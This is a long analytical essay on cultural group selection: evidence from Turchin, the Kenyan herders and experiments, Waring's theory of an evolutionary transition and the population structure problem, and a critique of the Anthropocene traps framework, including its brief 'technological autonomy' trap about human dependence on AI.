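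Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, doubts that these wars did much to spread customs. The clans fought mostly within their own language group, against people who lived much as they did, so one clan's victory over another changed little. Whole peoples rarely disappeared, which is why the island still has more than a thousand languages. Turchin thinks mountains and forest kept war local. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, a few peoples spread their languages over thousands of kilometers.

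This contrast matters because Turchin thinks that war was the main cause of large states. In 2013, he and his colleagues simulated the spread of such states across Africa and Eurasia and compared the results with historical maps, a comparison he considers good support for the theory. A later simulation, in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, uses the same historical data for the 3,000 years after 1500 BCE. It begins with mounted nomads on the steppe extorting wealth from farming societies, which pushes the farmers into larger states. A simulation that reproduces the historical map shows that war could have produced large states, but other processes might produce the same map.

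Thomas Currie, Turchin and colleagues compared explanations for the rise of large societies in 2020. Over the same span of history, large societies were more common where people had farmed for longer and where war was more intense, but not where the land had greater natural potential for farming. However, the study used distance from the steppe as its measure of how intense war was. Places near the steppe probably also got horses and long-distance trade early, so the result is weaker evidence for the role of war than it first appears.

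In a 2021 review, Turchin and Sergey Gavrilets drew on Seshat, a databank of past societies, and concluded that contact between societies, including war, trade in ideas and selective copying, was the most important source of large-scale change. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* identifies eight quantitative studies of the evolution of social complexity, and six of them use Seshat, so a mistake in how Seshat codes the past could affect most of them.

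### Cooperation among Kenyan herders

If competition between culturally different groups shaped the rules of cooperation, those rules should favor people from culturally similar groups, including strangers. Handley and Mathew tested this prediction in living people.

The researchers surveyed 793 people from nine clans of four peoples, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. These herders compete for water and pasture and sometimes raid each other's cattle. To measure cultural difference, the researchers asked people whether they agreed with 49 statements about norms, from family life to raiding. To measure cooperation, they told 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, and asked whether what the person did was right. The stranger came from the same clan, another clan of the same people, or a different people, and each participant heard only one version.

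Support for cooperation fell as cultural difference rose. An increase in $F_{ST}$ from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that a participant would endorse the cooperative act. Distance between the groups had no significant effect. When the researchers separated the norms by subject, differences over raiding predicted cooperation best, as one would expect if war had been the main form of competition.

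The prediction held when it could have failed, but the design can't distinguish cultural difference from ordinary loyalty to one's own people. The analysis assigned the same $F_{ST}$, an average over all six pairs of peoples, to nearly everyone who heard about a stranger from another people. The study therefore mostly compares people's attitudes toward their own clan, their own people and outsiders in general, and anything that makes people favor their own would produce a similar result. Cultural difference was also strongly correlated with distance (0.93), which makes their effects hard to separate. Handley and Mathew respond that differences over raiding were least correlated with distance and still predicted cooperation best.

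One version of the stories did name a particular foreign people, the Samburu, and it produced the opposite result. Rendille participants were more willing to cooperate with Samburu than with another Rendille clan, although they share more culture with other Rendille. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they need the friendship of the more numerous Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have deliberately shaped the rules to preserve that friendship.

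Cultural difference doesn't always lead to hostility in other species either. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* cites bonobo groups that prefer different prey but still tolerate each other.

### Competition in firms and laboratories

Experiments can show more directly whether competition between groups changes behavior within them. In a public goods game, each player can keep some money or pay it into a pot that grows and is then split equally, so the players are in the same position as the fishers on the lake. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports that making groups compete sharply raised contributions, even when experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round. Average earnings also rose, whereas in many experiments with punishment the cost of punishing outweighs the gain from cooperation.

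Competition between businesses may work similarly. Patrick Francois and colleagues found in 2018 that more competition between firms increased cooperation within them. Handley and Mathew considered this the most direct support yet for cultural group selection.

It isn't clear that either result involves selection, though. Groups that last for one round can't grow, split or die out. The players cooperated because competition made it worthwhile, and employees may do the same when a rival threatens their jobs. According to *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, only direct contests between groups should make people behave differently when a rival is present. If cooperative groups instead grow faster or attract imitators, their members have no reason to change when a competitor appears. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about selection through growth or copying.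 To show selection among firms, researchers would have to find that cooperative firms survived longer, expanded more or had more imitators, and that cooperation became more common as a result.

### The case against cultural group selection

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in a 2012 essay, *The False Allure of Group Selection*, that the theory of natural selection doesn't need another level. Joseph Henrich replied that biologists study sexual selection separately, even though it is part of natural selection, because the distinction has led to useful research. He thinks separating out competition between groups has also been useful in this way. That is a fair defense of the concept, but it doesn't show that group competition caused much of human cooperation.

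Skeptics also doubt that groups reproduce. A successful empire usually gets bigger and rarely produces smaller empires like itself. Some groups do have something like offspring. In the laser industry, companies founded by former employees of an older firm tend to inherit its abilities. But *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* argues that cultural group selection doesn't require reproduction, only that groups differ in their practices or institutions and that some of these spread between groups more than others. Among Maine's lobster-fishing gangs, a visible device like a radio might spread by imitation, while a good way of keeping accounts that other gangs can't see might spread only because gangs without it fail.

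This definition avoids the problem of reproduction, but it makes cultural group selection easy to find. A radio may spread simply because it helps whoever buys it, just as net mending would spread among the fishers even if the villages didn't compete. Restrained traits are the hard cases, because individuals would drop them if groups didn't compete.

Critics also question the role of conformity. *Why humans might help strangers* cites models in which nonconformists do better than conformists, and others in which conformity makes helping less likely to evolve. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* accepts that cultural groups compete but questions whether conformity or a readiness to punish any rule-breaker keeps them different. People seem to judge their institutions and reshape them to suit themselves. Supporters can answer that enforcement and the need to coordinate also preserve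 differences between groups. But if people redesign their rules whenever they see an advantage, bargaining within groups may shape those rules more than competition between groups does.

The two sides differ most sharply over punishment. If punishment can stabilize any norm, something else must explain why cooperative norms are so common, and competition between groups is a natural candidate. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* argues that no further explanation is needed. It draws on Boyd and Richerson's own work, in which punishing free riders was enough to sustain a good deal of cooperation. Every kind of norm became stable only when they added punishment for people who failed to punish others. The critics doubt that real people punish non-punishers, and think that modest punishment of free riders is enough to explain group cooperation.

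In a commentary on the 2016 survey, Amir, Jordan and Rand offer an example of how self-interest could produce a cooperative institution. If the members of a group vote on how much everyone must contribute, and the median vote binds them all, even a selfish member should vote for a high contribution, because no one can then free-ride. They also cite experiments in which people learned to prefer groups that punish free riders over groups that don't. Richerson and colleagues cite one of the same experiments to support their own theory, in which migration toward better-run groups is one route of cultural group selection. The experiment can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect people to move to the groups where they earn more.

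Handley and Mathew give a better reply with the example of cattle raiding. In one Turkana area, raids cause about half of all deaths among adult men. Everyone knows the cost, and elders periodically try to negotiate peace. If people simply adopted rules that benefited them, we would expect them to forbid raids on other peoples. Instead, the Turkana forbid raids on fellow Turkana, who number nearly a million, and approve of raids on outsiders. Competition between peoples would explain why the rule protects only other Turkana. Another possible explanation is that a peace treaty needs both sides to keep it, and either may gain by breaking it first. But the example does show that a people's norms can differ greatly from what they would collectively prefer.

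Cristina Acedo-Carmona and Antoni Gomila, in another commentary on the survey, think the theory focuses on the wrong groups. In their fieldwork in northern Ghana and in Oaxaca, Mexico, people cooperated mainly within small circles of trust based on past favors and friendship. Many ethnic groups had lived side by side in both regions for a long time without the more successful ones absorbing the rest. This is evidence against a version of the theory in which strong cultures always replace weak ones. It is weaker evidence against the version held by Richerson and colleagues, because they apply the theory only where groups compete, and because a useful practice can spread between peoples who keep their own languages and identities.

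Some evolutionary psychologists explain cooperation with strangers as a mistake. They argue that instincts that evolved in small groups, where people would usually meet again, misfire in large, anonymous societies. The idea resembles an evolutionary trap, except that the outcome is often good. Boyd and Richerson reply that mobile hunter-gatherers already cooperated in large numbers, for example by hunting together and building shared facilities. If so, large-scale cooperation is too old to be only a side effect of modern life.

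Even supporters of cultural group selection are unclear on how much of it happens through war and how much through imitation. The two are hard to separate because societies that lose a war, or fear losing one, often copy the stronger side's weapons and institutions. A record of when each group adopted a practice, and whether that was before or after a defeat, would help. Richerson and colleagues concede that they can't yet say how important cultural group selection has been relative to other causes of cooperation.

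## Why competition between societies may block care for one shared planet

Competition between groups may have helped build large, cooperative societies, but it may also harm the atmosphere and oceans that those societies share. Waring and colleagues think this conflict goes far back in human evolution. They start from a hypothesis that two of them, Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood, developed in earlier papers.

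### From genes to culture, from individuals to groups

In an evolutionary transition in individuality, organisms that once lived and reproduced separately become parts of a larger whole that reproduces as a unit. Single cells became animals this way, and some insects formed colonies where most members never breed. *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (Waring and Wood, 2021) proposes that humans are going through a similar change, from individuals to cultural groups. Waring and Wood think this is happening because culture is replacing genes as the main thing people inherit. They call the combined change an evolutionary transition in inheritance and individuality.

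Culture should win mainly because it is faster. Waring and Wood (2020), in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, an early version of the theory, compare the two systems with a formula that breeders use:

$$\Delta Z=\frac{h^2S}{G}$$

$\Delta Z$ is the yearly change in a trait. $h^2$ is the fraction of the differences between individuals that is inherited, $S$ is how much those who pass on the trait differ from the average, and $G$ is the number of years between receiving the trait and passing it on. For genes, $G$ is 20 or 30 years, but someone can pass on a recipe minutes after learning it. If $h^2$ and $S$ were equal, a practice that people usually passed on a year after learning it would change 25 times as fast as a genetic trait with a 25-year generation.

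Culture can therefore solve a problem before genes do. Caesarean sections save the lives of mothers and babies, so genes that make birth difficult become slightly more common, and later generations need surgeons a little more. Surgeons need hospitals and medical schools, which belong to groups. The more people depend on such solutions, the more their survival depends on which group they live in. If the transition ever finished, perhaps after thousands or millions of years, it would produce what Waring and colleagues call cultural superorganisms, societies with complete internal cooperation and presumably central control of reproduction.

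Waring and Wood made the case again in the journal *BioScience* in 2025. In the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, which announced the paper, Waring asks whether your genes or your country matters more to how your life turns out. Answering that requires measurements. The 2020 version of the theory proposed two, each running from 0 to 1:

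$$T_P=\frac{\eta_C^2}{\eta_C^2+\eta_G^2}\qquad\qquad T_\omega=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{group}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{total}}}$$

$T_P$ compares how much of the variation between people is explained by culture ($\eta_C^2$) and by genes ($\eta_G^2$). $T_\omega$ is the fraction of variation in people's fitness that lies between groups, or $F_{ST}$ with fitness as the trait. Both should approach 1 as the transition proceeds. Waring and Wood inferred this trend from examples such as medicine, and in 2025 they were still planning a long-term project to collect data.

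$T_P$ may also be a poor measure of dependence on culture. If every child in a country gets the same vaccines, vaccination explains none of the differences in survival among those children, and genes may explain more of them than before. $T_P$ would then fall even though everyone had come to rely on vaccines.

Many biologists doubt that humans are going through such a transition. In 2015 Eörs Szathmáry, who later co-wrote the Anthropocene paper, thought human groups were too transitory for a major transition "in a purely biological sense". Waring and Wood reply that only the cultures need to stay distinct, and that they can do so while people and genes move between them.

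This reply addresses migration but not reproduction. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, argues that societies typically can't reproduce on their own as groups, and that relaxing the reproduction requirement to include them could make the idea of such transitions incoherent. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, points to ties that cut across groups. A cell belongs to one animal, but a person may belong to a firm, a church and a country, none of which contains the others. Waring and Wood accept that memberships overlap, and suggest that fiercer competition might make group boundaries align.

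I find these objections strong against the idea of a superorganism, but the argument about the planet can survive without it.

Competition between societies may keep them from caring for the planet they share. This argument depends on only three assumptions: groups compete, taking more from nature helps them compete, and they all draw on the same atmosphere and oceans.

### The environmental ratchet

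Waring and colleagues describe the growth of human societies as a ratchet, which turns in only one direction. When a group finds a better way to get food or energy, it grows. The larger group has more people to invent things and more power over its neighbors, but it also needs more resources, so it extracts more and grows again. The world's largest city had about 1,000 people when farming began and about a million at the start of the industrial revolution. The largest today has about 25 million.

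Competition between societies can spread a way of life even when it makes people worse off. Waring and Wood note that early farmers were less healthy and less well fed than the foragers before them. Organized, well-armed farming states still spread over most of the world.

Studies of past populations support part of this account. Søgaard Jørgensen, Weinberger and Waring (2024), in *Evolution and sustainability*, describe work by Lima and colleagues, who found that prehistoric populations in several parts of the world grew faster than exponentially, as would be expected if population and technology boosted each other. But Gayo and colleagues, who studied farmers in the Atacama Desert over the last 2,000 years, linked population booms to peace and busts to war and drought. So growth and extraction may well reinforce each other without being driven by rivalry between groups.

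Rules for conserving a resource tend to come after the means of using it up. Whaling ships helped societies expand, whale populations fell, and governments agreed on limits only afterwards. Part of the delay is political, because a society can't pass an air-quality law for a whole continent until it governs that continent.

The delay mattered less when societies were small, because one group could ruin its own valley without harming people elsewhere. Since the industrial revolution, one large society has been able to change the climate for everyone. Waring and colleagues would define the Anthropocene by this condition, as the period in which the global environment determines how human evolution turns out.

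### The population structure problem

Waring and colleagues call the central difficulty the population structure problem. It rests on four premises:

- Competition between cultural groups drives human evolution in the very long term.
- Keeping the planet in good condition requires global laws and technical systems.
- Management rules emerge most reliably in societies as large as the resource, and so only after such societies have formed.
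- Competition among groups smaller than the whole planet favors traits that serve those groups.

If all four are true, humanity needs global rules that competition between groups can't produce. Competition could improve such rules only if there were many global societies, each in charge of its own planet. With one planet, selection has no alternatives to act on, as in the merged fishing village. In an interview with Nautilus, Waring contrasts this with irrigation, which groups improved over a long time by copying and refining one another's canals and reservoirs. He says it would help if we could look at Mars and see what its inhabitants had done wrong with their atmosphere.

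The premise that competition between groups drove most of human evolution is uncertain. Waring and colleagues themselves list the strength of cultural group selection as an open question, and say that most of the evidence comes from case studies. Even if the premise is true, other processes could still produce a particular institution. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, for example, explains cooperation through modest punishment alone.

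Some problems need global rules and others don't. Waring and colleagues ask how large an area the rules must cover and how much cooperation they require. To clean up a lake, only the people on its shore have to stop polluting it. To save an aquifer, farmers across a watershed may have to accept a large loss of income. Climate change needs worldwide coordination, but Waring and colleagues think it needs far less cooperation than a superorganism would, mainly an agreement about which energy sources to use. The climate therefore does need global rules, but societies can set them by agreement without becoming a single world society.

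Waring and colleagues support the claim that management follows the growth of societies by observing that strong fines for pollution are more common within nations than between them. But their whaling example suggests otherwise, because countries agreed to limit whaling without first merging into a single society spanning the ocean. A larger society may make management easier, but it isn't always necessary.

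The claim about smaller groups has the most support. A country that burns less coal is in the same position as the fisher who catches less. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Reply to Gross et al*, defend a model in which cooperation inside local groups undermines larger-scale cooperation. They add that the effect weakens as people deal with outsiders more often and move between groups.

Local relationships can also support a larger common good. In *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016), groups averaging 39 people played a public goods game. After each round, each player played a two-person cooperation game with each of two neighbors. People cooperated less with neighbors who had contributed little to the common pot, and low contributors gave more after both neighbors had refused to cooperate with them. This worked without competition between groups. However,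 the players were individuals under rules that the experimenters enforced, and states have no comparable enforcer.

Waring and colleagues conclude that competition among cultural groups "precludes" the evolution of global systems for managing the planet. Their premises imply only that selection among global societies can't produce such systems, and leave open whether negotiation or deliberate design could. Countries can also test parts of a global system separately. One country can try a carbon tax while others watch, although nobody can test a whole planet's climate policy in advance.

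Even a single system can undergo a kind of selection, called persistence selection, in which unstable arrangements collapse and new ones form until one lasts. Waring and colleagues doubt that this could save us, because reorganizing the whole planet would be very slow and competition among groups would probably counteract this selection. Learning this way would also be disastrous, because each failed attempt is a collapse.

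### Growing cooperation or growing conflict

Waring and colleagues contrast two possible futures. In the one they prefer, path A, societies cooperate more and more, and global systems for handling problems such as climate change grow out of voluntary agreements. They think selection works against this path because competition penalizes groups that help their rivals and because of the population structure problem.

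On path B, societies compete harder as resources run short. They first refuse to cooperate on the environment, then compete directly for resources, and may end up at war. Each stage favors the groups that compete best, which makes the next stage more likely. Waring and colleagues give nuclear weapons as an example, which nations developed and refined during the Second World War and the Cold War. They call path B the largest and final evolutionary trap. It could bring ecological collapse fairly soon, but they place human extinction in the very distant future.

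Experiments support one step in this argument, that competition between groups increases cooperation within them. In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016) removed the lowest-earning groups from the game, and players contributed very large amounts to their own groups. But this doesn't show that real societies would then fight over what they share.

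Waring and colleagues admit they lack the evidence to judge how realistic path B is. They cite a meta-analysis that found several causal links between natural resources and war, and a count in which 15 of 18 global catastrophic risks came from human activity. The count is weak support, because people can cause a catastrophe without competing, for example through a laboratory accident.

### Nations and companies

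Nations and companies both compete, but companies are replaced much faster. Waring and colleagues count about 200 nations, with a generation time of about 250 years, and an estimated 300 million companies that last less than 20 years on average. At those rates, roughly one nation and at least 15 million companies would disappear each year. Waring and colleagues therefore expect companies to adapt much faster than governments.

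Nations and companies have different incentives to protect resources. A nation is tied to a territory, so cultural selection should at least favor protecting the resources inside it. Waring and colleagues give oil reserves, farm subsidies and environmental regulations as examples of such protection. A company can exhaust a forest and move on, so selection should favor acquiring resources even if the damage falls on other people or comes later.

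The figures are rough. The 250-year figure comes from studies of ancient empires and a BBC article, and modern states may have different lifespans. The speed of cultural evolution also depends on more than lifespan, because a government can copy a foreign law within a few years without any state collapsing. Companies probably do adapt faster, but the difference in lifespans may overstate how much faster.

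Waring and colleagues also looked for signs that selection favors carbon emissions. Across countries, emissions per person in 2021 rose strongly with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Across large companies in the Fortune 500, total emissions in 2019 rose with revenue in 2015. They infer that countries and companies are probably under selection to emit more. They also think the correlations are at least partly causal, because burning fossil fuels is still the easiest way to get more energy.

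The correlation between companies' revenue and emissions could arise without any selection for emissions. Suppose two bakery chains emit the same amount per loaf, and one sells ten times as many loaves. It will have ten times the revenue and ten times the emissions, even if emitting more gives neither chain an advantage. A better test would compare emissions per dollar of revenue. The dates are also in the wrong order, since evidence of selection would show that firms with high emissions later grew or survived more than others. A list of the largest firms also leaves out those that failed.

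The national figures have similar problems. Income is part of the index, and richer people buy more fuel, so development may cause emissions as well as result from them. It's also unclear whether the index measures fitness. A highly developed country may attract migrants and imitators, but its people often have fewer children.

Such a correlation can show that high emissions and success currently go together, which is one condition for selection. As with cooperation in firms, researchers would also need evidence that emitting heavily caused the success and spread as a result. Even if selection favors high emissions, they might fall overall if enough governments and firms decided to cut them.

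### Trade, shared identity, treaties and foresight

Waring and colleagues consider several reasons for hope, including trade, which gives societies a stake in one another's prosperity. But they think the growth of trade has also been a main cause of the environmental crisis, and trade can hide the damage from those who cause it. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues summarize an argument by Dorninger and colleagues that people have less reason to stop harmful extraction when the harm occurs in distant places.

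A sense of belonging to humanity as a whole might also help. Zhang and colleagues found that people with this outlook tend to behave in more environmentally friendly ways, and that the outlook is more common among educated and religious people and less common among older people. These are correlations, so they don't show that spreading the outlook would change how governments act. Waring and colleagues add that contact between societies spreads both a shared identity and technology for burning fossil fuels.

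Treaties are a more direct challenge to the population structure problem. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. This global rule for managing a global resource emerged even though Earth has no rival planet to copy. Waring and colleagues acknowledge the protocol, along with the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement, and ask whether global governance can emerge without an evolutionary transition. The protocol shows that it sometimes can, but it is weaker evidence about climate change, because replacing a limited set of chemicals disrupts an economy much less than replacing fossil fuels.

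Foresight may be the most important thing missing from existing models of how groups evolve sustainable rules. Waring and colleagues note that these models leave out complex thought and planning, so people may solve shared problems more readily than the models predict. The ecologist Erle Ellis, who is more hopeful, argues that many past societies transformed themselves when they faced unprecedented environmental problems, and that today's societies are even more capable of doing so. For Ellis, the question is whether enough people will recognize this ability and demand its use.

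Foresight can partly replace trial and error. For example, scientists can predict how adding carbon dioxide will affect the climate without watching another planet warm. But a good forecast doesn't by itself solve a collective action problem like the fishers'.

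## How the Anthropocene traps framework uses selection between groups

Waring and colleagues describe worsening conflict over resources as one large evolutionary trap. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues, in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, start from much of the same theory but identify fourteen separate traps, from overspecialized farming to nuclear weapons and AI. They use "polycrisis" to mean several global crises that feed into one another. They sort the traps into three families by the process behind them, and competition between groups is the main process in only one.

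### From larger societies to global traps

The five global traps come from a feedback loop. Competition between groups favors larger and more complex societies, where people can specialize. Specialization makes production more efficient, so the economy grows and needs more resources. Societies can fight over those resources or cooperate to get them, for example through trade. Cooperation connects them more closely, which makes even larger societies possible, and the loop starts again.

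Suppose North village takes over its neighbors and becomes a town. Some people now only build boats and others only fish. The catch rises, the population grows, and soon the lake can't feed everyone. The town can then seize the next lake or buy fish from the people who live there.

Every step after the first has a trap. Specialization can lead to simplification, in which a system loses the variety it needs to survive a shock. For example, a region that grows only one crop can lose its whole harvest to one disease. Efficiency and growth can lead to "growth-for-growth", in which institutions pursue economic growth even when it no longer makes people better off. Rising resource needs can lead to overshoot, in which extraction pushes the climate or an ecosystem past a point from which it can't easily recover.

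The last step has two traps, one for each way of getting resources. Conflict can lead to division, a lasting breakdown of international cooperation. Cooperation can lead to contagion, because diseases and other shocks travel along the same routes as trade. Peaceful societies therefore still face four of the five global traps.

Selection between groups explains less of the multi-level selection loop than the name suggests. It drives the first step, and it helps explain division, because humanity as a whole has no rival group whose competition would favor global cooperation (the population structure problem). The other steps could happen in a country with no rivals, which might still plant one crop everywhere or empty its fishing grounds. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues cite published work for each arrow in their diagram, but they don't estimate how strong the effects are. Their framework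 applies the theory of cultural group selection and adds no new evidence for it.

### Innovation and hidden damage

The five technology traps come from a self-reinforcing innovation loop. New technologies have unintended consequences, which people often address with more technology. For instance, a farmer whose pesticide stops working may switch to a newer one. Culture is also cumulative, so each invention gives later inventors more to build on.

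Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues identify three links between the two loops:

- The need for more resources is one of the problems that prompt people to innovate.
- Larger and more cooperative societies are often able to invent more.
- New technology is one of the main ways that societies specialize, become more efficient and meet their resource needs.

The town that has outgrown its lake shows all three links. It has a reason to want a better net, enough people to support a full-time net maker, and a bigger catch once the net works. Competition between groups can speed up innovation through these links, but innovation would continue without it.

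The four remaining traps, called structural traps, arise because the two loops change the world quickly and connect distant places. When conditions change fast, people forget earlier conditions, so a young fisher may think a half-empty lake is normal. When goods come from far away, buyers don't see the damage that production causes. In both cases, people lack a signal that might have changed their behavior.

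The structural traps therefore resemble the seabird's mistake, while division resembles the fishers' collective action problem. The three families only partly match this distinction. For example, Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues class short-termism as a structural trap, but they also blame it on a mismatch between individual benefit and collective harm, which better information alone wouldn't fix.

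### Four phases and five trapping mechanisms

In this framework, a trap develops in four phases. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate them with antibiotic resistance:

1. In the initiation phase, people adopt something useful. Doctors and farmers begin to use antibiotics.
2. In the scaling phase, use spreads and people come to depend on it. Hospitals and farms rely on antibiotics, and turn to new classes of drugs as bacteria become resistant to old ones.
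3. In the masking phase, harm builds up unnoticed. Resistance spreads between countries while people take the drugs for granted and poor monitoring delays a response.
4. In the trapping phase, something makes it very hard to change course. Health systems can't function without antibiotics, and some bacteria may come to resist every available drug.

Bacteria and drug developers keep changing in response to each other, so the situation never settles, unlike a poverty trap, where a household or country is stuck in roughly the same state. The direction of change persists, but models that look for a stable end state may miss it.

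Five mechanisms can start the trapping phase. Constraints leave a system with too little variety to adapt, or with institutions that block change. Conflict keeps parties from agreeing on a better arrangement when each does fairly well under the present one. A tipping point is a threshold that is much easier to cross than to cross back over. Permanence means that a technology or material stays in the world once people have made it. Scale mismatch means that people decide locally or for the short term while the consequences are distant or long-lasting.

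The table gives the ratings that Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues published for all fourteen traps.

| Family | Trap | What goes wrong | Trapping mechanism | Phase | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Simplification | Specialized systems become vulnerable to shocks | Constraints | 4 | Growing |
| Global | Growth-for-growth | Institutions pursue growth at the expense of well-being | Constraints, conflict | 4 | Growing |
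| Global | Overshoot | Material growth pushes the Earth past tipping points | Tipping point | 4 | Growing |
| Global | Division | Global cooperation fails and conflict increases | Conflict | 3–4 | Mixed |
| Global | Contagion | Diseases and other shocks spread worldwide | Constraints | 4 | Growing |
| Technology | Infrastructure lock-in | Societies keep harmful infrastructure because they have already paid for it | Constraints | 3–4 | Mixed |
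| Technology | Chemical pollution | Long-lasting compounds harm people and ecosystems | Permanence, tipping point | 4 | Mixed |
| Technology | Existential technology | Arms races produce weapons of mass destruction | Permanence | 4 | Mixed |
| Technology | Technological autonomy | Automated systems that people rely on stop serving human needs | Permanence | 2–3 | Growing |
| Technology | Dis- and misinformation | Falsehoods spread and can destabilize democracies | Permanence, conflict | 3–4 | Growing |
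| Structural | Short-termism | People favor short-term benefits over long-term ones | Scale mismatch | 4 | Growing |
| Structural | Overconsumption | Consumers live far from the damage that production causes | Scale mismatch | 4 | Growing |
| Structural | Biosphere disconnect | City dwellers lose sight of the ecosystems they depend on | Scale mismatch | 3–4 | Growing |
| Structural | Local social capital loss | Online contact replaces local ties | Scale mismatch | 2–3 | Growing |

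Twelve of the traps may have reached the trapping phase, though four of those may still be in the masking phase. Ten are growing. Some of these trends are uncertain. For example, better monitoring may explain part of the apparent increase in outbreaks of new diseases.

### Technological autonomy

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues define the technological autonomy trap as the risk that increasingly autonomous technology will act in ways that don't match human goals. The danger comes from relying on systems that no longer serve people, so AI autonomy alone isn't a trap. A bank that lets software approve loans isn't trapped if the software serves customers well and the staff can take over when it fails.

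Reliance can grow without anyone choosing it. Globaia's *The Anthropocene Traps*, a 2026 online guide to the framework, points out that after an industry automates a job, the people who knew how to do it may be gone. The bank could keep its legal right to overrule the software but lose the loan officers who would know when to overrule it.

The indicators for this trap are investment in AI and robotics and the appearance of new kinds, such as generative AI and self-driving cars. Both were growing in 2023. Globaia reports that yearly investment in AI rose from about $5 billion to $176 billion in a decade. These indicators measure how much AI there is, but they are weak evidence of whether it serves people or whether people can still control it. A more direct indicator would be how long hospitals or banks could keep working with their AI systems switched off.

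Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues placed the trap between the scaling and masking phases. Researchers and governments were already trying to assess and prevent some of the risks, but signs of many future failures might still have been hidden. Most effects of AI on well-being were unknown, although researchers had studied how it can amplify social biases.

A technology can become a trap because it is rarely lost entirely. People pass on and store too much knowledge for that to happen often, and cheap digital storage makes it even less likely. Nuclear weapons are the clearest precedent. Countries have dismantled many warheads, but nobody has found a way to erase the knowledge of how to build them.

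Permanence explains why the risk from a technology may never disappear, but not why people would use it carelessly. Many countries could build nuclear weapons and don't. Similarly, a hospital can know that a diagnostic system exists and still require a radiologist to check its results, so a decision to drop the check needs another explanation.

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues found that technological autonomy also amplifies eight of the other thirteen traps. That ties it with division, short-termism and overconsumption for the most, though the lead is modest because the average is just under six. According to Globaia, the traps it amplifies include existential technology, through autonomous weapons, and division, through social media feeds that reward attention, as well as misinformation, short-termism and the loss of local ties. The machines involved are very different. A social media feed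 can divide a country while its owners can still switch it off, so its influence is not evidence that they have lost control.

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues attach technological autonomy to the innovation loop and not to selection between groups. Competition between groups could still affect it in three indirect ways:

- Rivalry can cause arms races, although their main example is nuclear weapons.
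- "Selfish corporations" may pursue short-term interests. This is an example of the conflict mechanism, which they don't list for technological autonomy.
- Unstable global cooperation could prevent countries from agreeing on limits for AI.

All three are plausible, but the paper doesn't develop any of them into an explanation of how people lose control of AI. It gives a reason to think society could have difficulty reversing its dependence on automation, but little support for the further claim that competition makes organizations give up human oversight.

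### Where the ratings come from

The ratings are the judgment of a small group at one institute. Between 2020 and 2022, the Stockholm Resilience Centre, which studies how societies and ecosystems cope with change, asked its staff which processes were shaping the Anthropocene. Twenty-eight people replied and named 61 processes. Participants then attended four seminars on evolution. Ten of the paper's authors then suggested traps in writing, and eight people at one half-day workshop and fourteen at another turned the suggestions into the final list. Three authors rated the traps using data, published research and their own expertise, and consulted their co-authors.

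The preparatory seminars probably influenced the framework. One speaker was David Sloan Wilson, a leading defender of multilevel selection, and participants who had just heard about the theory were more likely to use it to organize what they found. The theory's prominence in the framework is therefore not independent support for it.

The three criteria for a trap (a useful start, actual or possible harm worldwide, and a mechanism that makes it hard to leave) were also easy to meet. Ozone-destroying chemicals would probably have qualified in 1980, because they were useful in refrigerators, their damage was hard to see, and they stay in the atmosphere for decades, but governments phased them out. We can't tell from a list of present dangers how often societies escape such dangers, and calling all of them traps may make escape sound less likely than it is.

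The same three authors rated how each of the fourteen traps affects each of the others, on a five-point scale from dampening to amplifying. They found an effect in 87 of the 182 pairs. The main text counts 83 amplifying effects and 6 dampening ones, which add up to 89. The abstract gives 45% of all pairs as amplifying and 3% as dampening, which fits 81 and 6, for a total of 87. Globaia, which draws on the paper's supplementary tables, gives 93% and 7% of the 87, which also fits 81 and 6.

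The mistake doesn't change the conclusion that the traps mostly reinforce one another, but the method might have biased it. People studying a list of dangers can easily think of ways one could worsen another, and may overlook ways one could reduce another. For example, a pandemic that grounds airplanes also cuts emissions. Counting effects also gives slight and decisive ones equal weight, so the total can't show which trap to tackle first.

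Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues call their assessment a "first step" and invite others to scrutinize it. *Evolutionary traps for humanity*, a summary by Global Economic Dynamics and the Biosphere, a research program where several of them work, calls it a "first scoping effort". Both descriptions seem right. The framework is a useful list of hypotheses about how global problems persist and interact, but its numbers are expert opinions rather than measurements.

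### What has changed since 2023

The rating for technological autonomy is the most clearly outdated. Globaia still shows phase 2–3 because it took its phases from the 2023 tables, but it also describes AI agents that now take part in decisions the people affected can't inspect. It says that failures such as biased algorithms and invented facts are well documented but rarely change how organizations use AI, so ignorance of the failures is no longer the main obstacle to change.

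Dependence has deepened too. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the environmental risks of AI, describes AI as becoming entrenched in infrastructure. Data centers and their supply chains are expensive and long-lasting, so they are hard to change once built. The study also finds that institutions and ways of thinking become locked in. In the framework's terms, these are constraints, a mechanism the 2023 table doesn't list for this trap.

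A rating of 3–4 now seems more accurate. AI is arguably already permanent, because developers have released many capable models for download and nobody can recall every copy. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues put nuclear weapons in phase 4 on similar grounds. But many organizations could still stop using a particular AI system, so a plain 4 would be too high.

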